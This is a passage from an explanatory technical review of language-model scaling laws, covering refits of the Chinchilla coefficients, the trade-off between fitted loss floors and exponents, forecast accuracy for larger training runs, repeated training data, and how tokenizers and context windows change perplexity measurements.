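| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The published coefficients matched the recovered losses poorly, mostly because they had been rounded. The more precise values remained in comments in the paper's source file. Because the number of training tokens, D, is so large, rounding its exponent β alone raises the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

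Even the unrounded coefficients fitted clearly worse than the new ones, because the program that searched for them stopped too early. It averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the quantity it was minimising so small that the search met its stopping rule before reaching the best fit. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake.

The same fault produced confidence intervals that were far too narrow. The 2022 paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate is 0.51, with an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide. That estimate agrees with the other two methods in the 2022 paper, but for runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, the refit is still consistent with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per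 parameter.

The new coefficients also change the expected gain from scale. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974

With ten times as many of each, and so 100 times the compute, the loss is

L = 1.817 + 0.037 + 0.032 = 1.886

Under the refit, the loss falls by 0.09, compared with 0.12 under the published coefficients (or 0.115 using the unrounded originals). Perplexity falls by 8 percent instead of 12. The removable part of the loss shrinks faster under the refit, by 56 percent instead of 50, but it starts smaller. Beyond Chinchilla, unlimited scale could lower the loss by only 0.16, compared with 0.25 under the published coefficients.

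These figures also depend on the five excluded runs, out of 245. Putting them back raises the floor to 1.89 and β to 0.45, and shrinks the gain from 100 times the compute to about 0.07. This changes the forecast of the loss considerably, but the exponent for the best model size stays at 0.51, so the advice on how to divide compute doesn't change.

### Why the floor and the exponents trade off

A training run measures only the total loss. Fitting a curve means splitting that loss into a constant floor and an excess that shrinks with scale, and several splits can match the data almost equally well.

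Raising the assumed floor by 0.11 lowers the excess by 0.11 at every scale, which is a small share of the excess for a small run and a large share for a big one. The line through the excesses therefore becomes steeper on logarithmic axes, so a higher floor goes with a larger exponent. The two changes largely cancel out within the range of the data.

The next table shows this for the compute formula with Hoffmann's published coefficients, L = 1.69 + 1,070/C^0.1535. The alternative, L = 1.80 + 3,010/C^0.179, has a floor set 0.11 higher, with the other coefficients chosen to match the original formula between 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations.

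| Training compute | Loss with floor of 1.69 | Loss with floor of 1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.60 | 2.59 |
| 10²¹ | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 2.15 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 1.95 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 1.87 |

Up to 10²² operations, the curves differ by at most 0.01, which is about the precision of the losses that Besiroglu and colleagues read from the figure. At 10²⁶ operations they differ by 0.07, and the original curve already predicts a loss lower than the alternative allows with any amount of compute.

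Leaving out the floor altogether instead lowers the fitted exponent, because a power law without a floor can match a flattening curve only by falling more slowly. Kaplan's direct fit of loss against compute has an exponent of 0.057, while the loss above the floor in Hoffmann's formula falls with an exponent of 0.155, or 0.178 after the refit. When Pearce and Song fitted a power law without a floor to their simulated small models, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. Most of the apparent conflict between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's loss curves thus comes from the form of the equation, how embeddings are counted and the range of model sizes.

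In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured this ambiguity in four real sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. They fitted Hoffmann's formula with a close variant of the usual procedure, then searched for other coefficients that matched the runs at least as well but gave the most divergent predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the dataset, the most pessimistic curve predicted that reaching a given loss would take between 14 and 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one predicted.

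Part of that spread comes from imperfect searches for the best fit, since the usual fit's error was 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible value. But a better search does not remove the problem. On a synthetic dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves with errors within 1 percent of the minimum that still differed by a factor of 75 in compute. They recommend reporting the full range of forecasts from near-optimal fits instead of a single curve.

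The constants A and B are even harder to determine than the floor. In a noise-free example from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, changing either one near the best fit barely affects the fitting error, because small changes in the exponents can compensate. This is why the standard error of B in the Chinchilla refit is more than half of B itself. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* proposes searching only over α and β, and using ordinary linear regression to find the best E, A and B for each pair. This makes the calculation much more stable, but it doesn't add information that the training runs lack.

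The choice of runs can make matters worse. Many developers train every model in a study at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so that D = kN for some fixed k. Hoffmann's formula then becomes

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × k^(−β) × N^(−β)

If α and β are nearly equal, as they usually are, the last two terms rise and fall together, and a fit can determine little more than their sum. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) derived a test for whether a set of tokens-per-parameter ratios is varied enough to separate the terms. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed. Hoffmann's passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most of the failures were moderate, and Kricheli and colleagues say these designs only weakly determine the split between parameters and data. They also trained about 1,900 small models. In 97 percent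 of comparisons, fits to runs with scattered ratios predicted held-out losses better than fits to runs at twelve fixed ratios.

### Fitting choices and missing detail

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that most did not report enough to be reproduced. Of the 51, 45 gave a fitted law, but only 28 described how they fitted it. Nineteen shared their analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or the saved models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or training operations, although that choice accounts for much of the gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results. Among the papers that stated their number of data points, most used fewer than 50.

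The survey also tests how much such details matter, using the recovered Chinchilla data, Porian's runs and a new set of models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Every choice it examines affects the result:

- Using one learning rate for all model sizes, instead of finding the best rate for each, changed the fitted law dramatically.
- Dropping all models above about 100 million parameters caused a major shift in the best ratio of tokens to parameters.
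- When the data included only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum for large budgets was below 18. With only runs of at least 22, it was above 22.
- In Porian's data, leaving embeddings out of N changed the law substantially, but leaving them out of C had little effect.
- Changing the error measure mattered less than most other choices, though the recommended amount of data still varied widely.

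The starting point of the search mattered too. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a search that began at the published 2022 coefficients ended close to them, although searching from the full grid of starting points found a better fit. A researcher who used the published values as a first guess could therefore have seemed to confirm them. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer could not obtain a usable law with Kaplan's joint formula, and they suspect that missing detail in the 2020 paper is part of the reason.

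Some errors would remain even with complete reporting and perfect data. Hoffmann's fixed-budget method fits a parabola to a loss curve that isn't parabolic. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* applies the method to noise-free losses generated from Hoffmann's own formula and extrapolates to 10²⁴ operations. When the model sizes range from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum, the method underestimates the optimal number of tokens by 5 percent. Narrowing the range to between half and twice the optimum cuts the error to 0.3 percent. Centring the range on the wrong size causes further errors, and if the centre drifts relative to the optimum as budgets grow, the exponent is also wrong.

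The paper uses results that Meta published for its Llama 3 models to estimate what these errors could cost. At the largest model's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the parabola method recommends about 60 percent more tokens than a direct fit of the three-term formula. Following that recommendation would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The two methods nearly agree once badly centred and almost flat curves are removed.

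The three-term formula itself is also a source of error. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted it to two large grids of training runs and found systematic errors where models had very little or very much data for their size. They propose adding one exponent, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. Any other value makes the benefit of extra data depend on model size, as in Kaplan's formula. Allowing other values reduced the average error on held-out runs within the range of the data from 0.77 to 0.41 percent on one grid and from 0.81 to 0.33 percent on the other. These are small differences in loss, but Videau and colleagues report that the two formulas' best ratios of tokens to parameters differ by up to a factor of 100 at the largest compute budgets.

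The advice to scale parameters and tokens about equally has nevertheless held up under a good deal of testing. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately distorted the parameter counts in the Chinchilla data in four ways, and the main results held even when the changes were sizable. The most damaging distortions were additive or systematic errors, which could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters appear to rise or fall with compute. For example, adding a fixed number of parameters to every model changes a small model's count by a much larger percentage than a big one's, much as leaving out the embeddings did in 2020.

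## How well does a fitted curve predict larger training runs?

A curve fitted to small training runs can predict the loss of a run about 300 times larger to within 1 percent if the model design, training data and training method stay the same. Errors are larger when the training text repeats many times or when the small models are badly tuned.

A 1 percent error in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, because most of the loss is a floor that scaling cannot lower. According to Hoffmann's formula, a developer at Chinchilla's scale needs about 70 percent more compute to lower the loss by 1 percent.

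### The GPT-4 prediction

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, c is the floor and b is negative. This is the power law with a floor in different letters. OpenAI fitted it to smaller models that it had trained with the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts the whole range, from the smallest model to GPT-4, at about ten orders of magnitude. The small runs therefore covered about six orders, and the forecast reached across the other four.

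The test text was OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began and used no partial results from it. Tuning a run of that size by trial and error is impractical, so OpenAI wanted training methods that behaved the same way at every scale, and it used the prediction to check that they did.

OpenAI calls the prediction highly accurate, and its chart shows GPT-4 on the curve, but the company gives no percentage error and no values for a, b or c. It also withholds the model's size, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Outsiders can't repeat the fit or check how OpenAI chose its small runs.

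Later forecasts are easier to check. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of open models with training budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. The Marin team registered a forecast for the largest, which has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2 percent of the final loss and used about 1/300 of the compute of the full run.

The team later preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (here 16 billion of 129 billion). Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the actual loss was lower, so the forecast was too high.

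### Farseer

Li and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company StepFun, wrote the Farseer formula so that the benefit of extra text depends on model size:

L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N) / D^A(N)

B and the exponent on D, which are constants in Hoffmann's formula, are functions of N here. The fitted functions are

A(N) = exp(0.424 − 0.124 × N^0.123)

B(N) = exp(88.01 × N^(−0.1) − 6.287)

U(N) = exp(−0.021 × N^0.169 − 0.091)

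With these values, the exponent on D is about 0.42 for a model with 200 million parameters and 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion. Doubling the training text therefore cuts the data term by 25 percent for the smaller model but only 13 percent for the larger one.

Li and colleagues trained about 1,000 models, which took roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Model sizes and token counts rose in steps of √2. About 80 percent of the training text was English web pages, and the rest was mostly code, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. The test set had 30 million tokens of web pages, books and academic papers, which they filtered to a higher quality than the training text. They measured the loss in bits per character, a measure similar to bits per byte.

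They fitted the formula in stages. For each model size, they took the difference in loss between neighbouring amounts of text, D and √2 × D. This cancels everything that depends only on model size, including any floor, and the differences lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line's slope gives A for that model size, and its height gives B. They then fitted smooth functions of N to the A and B values, subtracted the data term from the measured losses and fitted U(N) to the remainder.

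Li and colleagues tested their formula, Farseer, by predicting six runs outside the fitted grid. The largest had 25.1 billion parameters, about four times as many as any model in the fit, and the prediction was off by 0.47 percent. Over all six runs, Farseer's average error was 0.50 percent, which is 81 percent lower than the 2.68 percent for Hoffmann's formula. The paper reports a 433 percent reduction in error, but that figure is about how much higher Hoffmann's error was than Farseer's.

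Predictions were more accurate when the fit included models closer in size to the target. When the fit included only models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, the prediction error for 6.4-billion-parameter models was 0.60 percent. The error fell to 0.06 percent when the fit included models of up to 5.4 billion parameters.

Videau and colleagues, who proposed the Skaling formula, found a smaller advantage when they independently fitted all three formulas to Farseer's published runs using the same method. They tested the fits on seven runs far outside the grid and, separately, on the 112 highest-compute runs in a set covering 14 token-to-parameter ratios.

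| Formula | Li's six runs | Videau's seven distant runs | Videau's 112 most expensive runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 2.68% | 2.46% | 2.34% |
| Farseer | 0.50% | 2.43% | 0.80% |
| Skaling | not tested | 2.31% | 0.60% |

On the distant runs, Farseer was hardly better than Hoffmann's formula. But Farseer's error on those runs varied by about 1.9 percentage points between repeated fits, and Videau and colleagues found its nine coefficients hard to fit even with Li's own program. The gap between 0.50 and 2.43 percent may therefore be due more to the fitting than to the formula.

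The team also trained its own grid of models and used it to predict three larger runs of about 10²² operations. The errors were 5.2 percent for Hoffmann's formula, 4.0 percent for Farseer and 0.7 percent for Skaling. The error in Hoffmann's formula was not apparent from its fit within the grid, where it explained 99.2 percent of the variation in held-out losses.

A formula can also forecast well but imply something impossible at larger scales. As N grows without limit, the loss predicted by Farseer's fit falls to about 0.002 bits per character, whatever the amount of training text, and no model could predict real text that well. Skaling has a similar weakness. Its fitted floor on the same runs is 0.03, compared with 0.45 for Hoffmann's formula. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor is near zero, because none of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off.

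Fitted curves are less reliable for deciding how to allocate compute than for predicting loss. Li's formula implies that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, but Videau and colleagues estimated the trend from the same loss measurements without assuming a formula and found that the ratio falls.

### How far a forecast can reach

An error in the fitted exponent causes larger prediction errors the further the curve is extrapolated. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted excess over the floor is off by about 2 percent after a tenfold increase in compute and by about 9 percent after a 10,000-fold increase. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* shows the same growth in error in a simulated fit, even with the floor treated as known.

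Leaving out the floor causes much larger errors. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested this on a series of models with up to 12 billion parameters. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the largest model. Adding a floor cut the average error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 22 to 6 percent. For models trained on a deduplicated version of the data, the error fell from 22 to 10 percent. Even with a floor, the errors are far above those of the forecasts for large, mixed test sets.

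The same paper fitted 221 of the recovered Chinchilla runs, those with up to 4 billion parameters, and used the fits to predict the larger runs. The average error was 1.34 percent for a power law and 0.79 percent for a surface that is quadratic in the logarithms and so can bend.

Researchers often attach confidence intervals to forecasts from a fitted curve, but the usual method assumes that the curve's formula is correct. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated forecasts beyond the fitted range and found that standard intervals missed the true loss more often than they should. An interval can be narrow because the fitted runs lie close to the curve, even if the true trend bends away from it just beyond those runs.

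### Training past the compute-optimal point

Many developers train small models far past the compute-optimal point to save on running costs. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, for example, was trained on 290 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had not checked how well their formula predicts such runs.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The ratio of tokens to parameters, M, ranged from 5 to 640. They started from Hoffmann's formula and assumed that its two exponents are equal. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, the formula becomes

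L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where η is half the shared exponent and a and b are constants. The exponent on compute does not depend on M. On logarithmic axes, the excess loss for each ratio should follow its own straight line, and all the lines should be parallel. This is what the team found on three training datasets.

The formula also gives the increase in loss from training a smaller model on more data with the same compute. With η at 0.15, close to Hoffmann's exponent for compute, a model trained at 32 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters has between a fifth and a sixth as many parameters as the compute-optimal model, and its excess loss is 14 percent higher. A compute-optimal run could reach that loss with about 42 percent of the compute.

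Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to only five runs. Four used 20 tokens per parameter and one used 320. Without the fifth run, the fit could not have separated a from b, which is the problem that Kricheli and colleagues describe for studies with a single ratio. The team then predicted the loss of two much larger models on web text:

- a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter
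- a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter

Both predictions were within 0.7 percent. Gadre and colleagues report that the fit used about 300 times less compute than the large runs. That figure includes the five fitted runs but not the 435 small models the team searched to choose the designs of those five. The team also removed a group of small models that had done better than the trend. These forecasts are therefore a less strict test than a forecast that a developer registers in advance.

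Models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend of parallel lines. Predictions also often failed when models trained on C4, a filtered English dataset, were tested on computer code, although the same models' losses on German followed the curve.

### Repeated training text

Hoffmann's formula treats every training token as new. Developers who run out of suitable text can train on the same text again, and each pass is called an epoch. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, to measure how much repeated tokens improve a model. When they trained the largest model for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than when they trained it for one epoch on 178 billion.

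They kept Hoffmann's formula but replaced D with a smaller, effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of extra epochs after the first. The constant 15 comes from the fit. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 times the unique text, 16 epochs are worth 10.5 times and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 times. (The paper makes a similar adjustment for models with too many parameters for their data.)

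Under this formula, more repetition can never raise the loss, but in the experiments it sometimes did. The predicted loss was much too low for runs whose loss began to rise during training, such as one with 44 epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately left this effect out because they expected better regularization (any method that discourages a model from memorizing its training text) to prevent it.

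Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the missing effect. In their simplest version, repeated tokens count as new ones in Hoffmann's formula, but the loss also includes a penalty:

penalty = P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and with parameters per unique token, so it is largest when a large model trains repeatedly on a small text. More flexible versions showed that each further epoch does more damage than the one before.

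A good fit does not prove that a formula gives good advice, so the team trained the model that each formula recommended. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens:

| Formula | Compute | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| Muennighoff | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| Lovelace | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
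| Hoffmann | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

A developer who followed either of the older formulas would have doubled the compute and got a worse model.

The studies disagreed about large models. Muennighoff and colleagues advised spending extra compute mainly on more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues advised larger models and, at high budgets, fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trace much of the conflict over model size to what each study held fixed. They compared repeated runs with runs of the same length on new text, and found that the extra loss depends almost entirely on one quantity:

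extra loss = 0.0203 × (R × N/U)^1.07 bits per byte

For a model with 300 million parameters and four epochs, this gives 0.003 bits per byte with 6 billion unique tokens and 0.012 with 1.5 billion. If the unique text stays the same, larger models should repeat it less. In their experiments, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. If the unique text grows along with the model, the best number of epochs hardly changes.

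Chai and Xiong also found no single number of epochs that is safe for every run. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five epochs when a run had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, but after about ten epochs when it had 300. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical analysis of a simpler model and from language-model experiments.

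Token counts don't fully determine the loss. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text several times in a row instead of spreading the repeats over the whole run, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the token counts were the same.

Forecasts for models trained on repeated text are also less accurate so far. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a formula to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters and used it to predict results for models with 60 million to 600 million, trained for up to 64 epochs. The typical error was about 8 percent, more than ten times that of Gadre's forecasts, although the paper describes the result as a clean transfer.

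The size of the penalty also depends on the training method. Lovelace and colleagues cut it by about 70 percent with much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combined strong weight decay with random masking of the input, and estimated that the masking helped as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. A repetition curve measured without these methods would overestimate the penalty for a developer who uses them.

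### What very small models can show

Small experiments are most useful for choosing between methods, because a developer then needs the right ranking more than an exact loss. Earlier work had found models below about 100 million parameters unreliable for this. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that tuning is the cause. They fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on models with up to 268 million.

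The results depended on how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the team tried at each scale. With 4 combinations, the team saw no scaling law, and with 16 the points were still too noisy to fit reliably. A scaling law appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256. Small models need this search because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9 percent of random settings brought a 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28.1 percent for a 134-million-parameter model.

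Lourie and colleagues tested how well a fitted curve predicted the loss, and six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable curves. The counting method mattered more in the dispute between Kaplan and Hoffmann because that dispute was about the best model size for a given compute budget.

Lourie and colleagues then tried to settle an old question about transformers using only small models: whether to normalize the signal before each processing step (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). The original design used post-norm, and later designs use pre-norm. Researchers took nearly three years to agree that pre-norm is better. The team trained hundreds of models of each design with 4 million and 34 million parameters, fitted curves and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm had the lower loss across this range and was easier to tune. The search took little compute, since one run with a billion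 parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

The fitted curves did not give a clear ranking of the two designs at much larger scales. The curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better if each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both shared one. The small runs were not enough to tell which assumption was right. Curves fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed well near the data, and small-model curves predicted losses at about ten times the scale, but the estimated floors varied widely. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise comparing methods near the data rather than by their extrapolated final losses. They chose pre-norm partly because it was easier to tune.

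The answer to this question was also already known, so the result shows that developers could have used small models to find the right design, but not how often small models would give the wrong answer to a new question. The method applies only when the training data stay the same, so developers cannot yet use small runs of this kind to predict which dataset will be better at scale.

### A fixed recipe and the frontier

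All the successful forecasts above were for larger runs of a recipe that the developer had already tried at small scale. Li and colleagues make this condition explicit by treating each combination of model family and training dataset as having its own loss surface. Farseer's formula also worked for models trained on a mix of English and Chinese text, with an error of 0.08 percent at 3.2 billion parameters, but only after the team refitted it to smaller models trained on that mix.

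Refitted curves can differ considerably. Videau and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula to Farseer's runs and to their own. According to the fits, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 25 percent of the excess loss in Farseer's runs and 31 percent in Videau's. The two sets of runs differ in more than one way, so the comparison does not show which part of the training recipe accounts for the gap.

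The frontier is the series of best models that developers have trained at each date. Its loss falls because developers use more compute and improve the recipe. Suppose each new model uses ten times the compute of the last, and its recipe improvements help as much as tripling the compute again. With Hoffmann's exponent, each model would remove 41 percent of the excess loss, instead of the 30 percent expected from compute alone. A curve fitted to the original recipe would predict too high a loss for every later model. A curve fitted to the whole series would have an exponent of 0.23 instead of 0.15, although no single recipe scales that fast, and its predictions would fail as soon as the improvements slowed down or sped up.

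A new recipe can also change the exponent if its advantage grows with scale. Forecasting the frontier therefore requires predicting future research as well as fitting a loss curve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham compared 13 OpenAI base models whose recipes changed over time, so the recent acceleration in that series is not evidence that any one recipe's scaling law failed.

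## How does the way perplexity is measured change the numbers?

Changing only the scoring method can improve a model's score by about as much as doubling its training compute. The effect on the scaling trend depends on how the score change varies with model size. Multiplying every loss by the same number shifts the curve on logarithmic axes without changing the exponent. Adding the same amount to every loss raises the fitted floor, while the excess above it falls as before. If the effect is larger for small models than for large ones, or the reverse, the slope changes too.

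### From words to bytes

Early benchmarks avoided the tokenizer problem by fixing the vocabulary. The usual version of the Penn Treebank, about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* articles, kept the 10,000 most common words, replaced all others with a single marker, and dropped capital letters and punctuation. Perplexity per word was comparable across models because they all predicted the same units, but it was artificially low because no model had to guess which rare word came next. WikiText-103, released in 2016, has about 103 million words of Wikipedia articles, keeps capitals and punctuation, and has a vocabulary of roughly 268,000 words.

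Today's models split text into tokens differently, so their per-token perplexities can't be compared directly. Biderman and colleagues credit The Pile (2020) with popularizing bits per byte as a remedy. Their testing software also reports perplexity per word and per byte. All three measures divide the total loss by the number of words or bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the model.

The example below shows why this matters. Two models with different tokenizers score the same 1,000-byte passage.

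| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Perplexity per token | 2.72 | 3.32 |
| Total loss | 250 | 240 |
| Bits per byte | 0.361 | 0.346 |

Model B has the higher perplexity per token but compresses the passage into 4 percent fewer bits. Its tokens are longer, so each one is harder to predict, but the passage contains fewer of them.

When the tokenizer and test text are fixed, converting loss per token to bits per byte multiplies every loss by the same constant, so the scaling exponent doesn't change. This reasoning does not apply to models trained with a different tokenizer.

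### Training with a different tokenizer

In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 320 models on English web text with five tokenizers. The standard tokenizer used byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. Another used the same vocabulary with 90 percent of it disabled, which gave shorter tokens. SuperBPE allows tokens that span several words, and the character tokenizer treats almost every character as a token. The table gives the lowest bits per byte that four of the tokenizers reached at each compute budget.

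| Training compute | Characters | BPE, 90% disabled | BPE | SuperBPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.268 | 1.082 | 1.064 | 1.068 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.052 | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| 10²¹ | 0.925 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.876 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.858 |
| Bytes per token | 1.01 | 3.71 | 4.57 | 6.16 |

The gaps between the curves change as compute grows. The character models start 0.20 behind standard BPE and end 0.05 behind, while SuperBPE's gap doubles from 0.005 to 0.010. BPE with the reduced vocabulary starts behind standard BPE and finishes 0.001 ahead. That lead is too small to mean much by itself, and Limisiewicz and colleagues rely instead on the trend fitted across all budgets, in which the best number of bytes per token falls as compute grows. A tokenizer can therefore change the slope of the curve as well as its level, even when researchers measure the loss in bits per byte.

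The tokenizer also affects the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. In the same study, the best ratio stayed close to 60 bytes of English text per parameter, regardless of the tokenizer. At that ratio, a model needs about 13 tokens per parameter with standard BPE, 10 with SuperBPE and 59 with characters.

Which tokenizer looks better can depend on whether models are compared at equal parameter counts or equal compute. *Byte Language Models* compares models that read single bytes with models that use a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens. The byte models had lower bits per byte at equal parameter counts but higher bits per byte at equal compute. A byte model makes about four times as many predictions for the same text, so it uses more compute per parameter. The byte models also had two training aids that the token models lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tokenizer.

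Schaeffer and Koyejo found a subtler bias by scoring untrained models, which give every vocabulary entry the same probability. For a vocabulary of V entries,

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits to predict. An untrained byte-level model scores exactly 8 bits per byte, while an untrained model with the table's standard BPE tokenizer, which has 128,000 entries, would score about 3.7. The second score is lower because the tokenizer's vocabulary already reflects which strings are common. On English web text, the best vocabulary for an untrained model had about 24,000 entries, compared with 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. Two released tokenizers with 200,000 entries each, one BPE and one SuperBPE, differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

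An older alternative, the unigram-normalized loss, subtracts the loss of a predictor that uses only each token's frequency. Its proponents reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that nearly all of this correlation came from mixing small and large models, and that it fell to 0.057 after they subtracted the average for each model size. On the same runs, bits per character was always best with the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 entries, while the normalized loss was best with vocabularies between 10,240 and 48,128.

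They also proved that no measure can have all three properties researchers might want: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte has the first two. It is a sound way to compare how well two complete systems, tokenizer included, compress a text, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the model.

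### Context length and sliding windows

A model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in its context window, and its predictions improve with more context. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on a token fell as a power law with its position in a 1,024-token window. The reported loss is an average over these positions. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds a theory on this relationship between context and loss, assuming that the entropy of the next token also falls as a power law as the context lengthens.

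A test text is usually longer than the model's window, so researchers have to split it. Scoring separate blocks takes the least compute, but the first tokens of each block have almost no context. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) calls this the early token curse. A sliding window instead moves forward by a fixed stride and scores only the new tokens. For eight words and a window of four, separate blocks take two passes through the model, while a window that moves one word at a time takes five. *Shortformer* (2020) states that with a window of L tokens and a stride of S, the model always has at least L − S + 1 tokens of context after the first window.

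*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses a public contest that OpenAI ran in 2026 for the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains in under ten minutes. The starting model scored 1.224 bits per byte when the text was split into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, which gave the average token 512 tokens of context. A sliding window with a stride of 64 gave almost every token at least 960 tokens of context and lowered the same model's score by 0.032, but it needed 16 times as many passes. In the experiments of Limisiewicz and colleagues, doubling the compute from 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²⁰ operations lowered the standard BPE score by slightly less, 0.028.

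*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) proposes a stride of a quarter of the window as a compromise that uses less compute and still gives the average token seven-eighths of the full context. It also warns that cutting texts at each model's own window length biases comparisons between models with different windows. Tokenizers cause a similar problem because the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of text. A window of 2,048 tokens holds about 7,600 bytes at 3.71 bytes per token and 12,600 bytes at 6.16. Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this by giving every model 8,192 bytes of context.

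When every model uses the same context window, the window's length mostly shifts the perplexity curve, though not by exactly the same amount at every model size. In the 2020 experiments, larger models made faster use of the first few tokens of context, but fairly small models trained with only eight tokens of context could beat the largest long-context model on the earliest tokens. If a developer lengthens the window from one model to the next, perplexity will fall faster across the series than it would from scale alone.

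### Document boundaries, formatting and encoding

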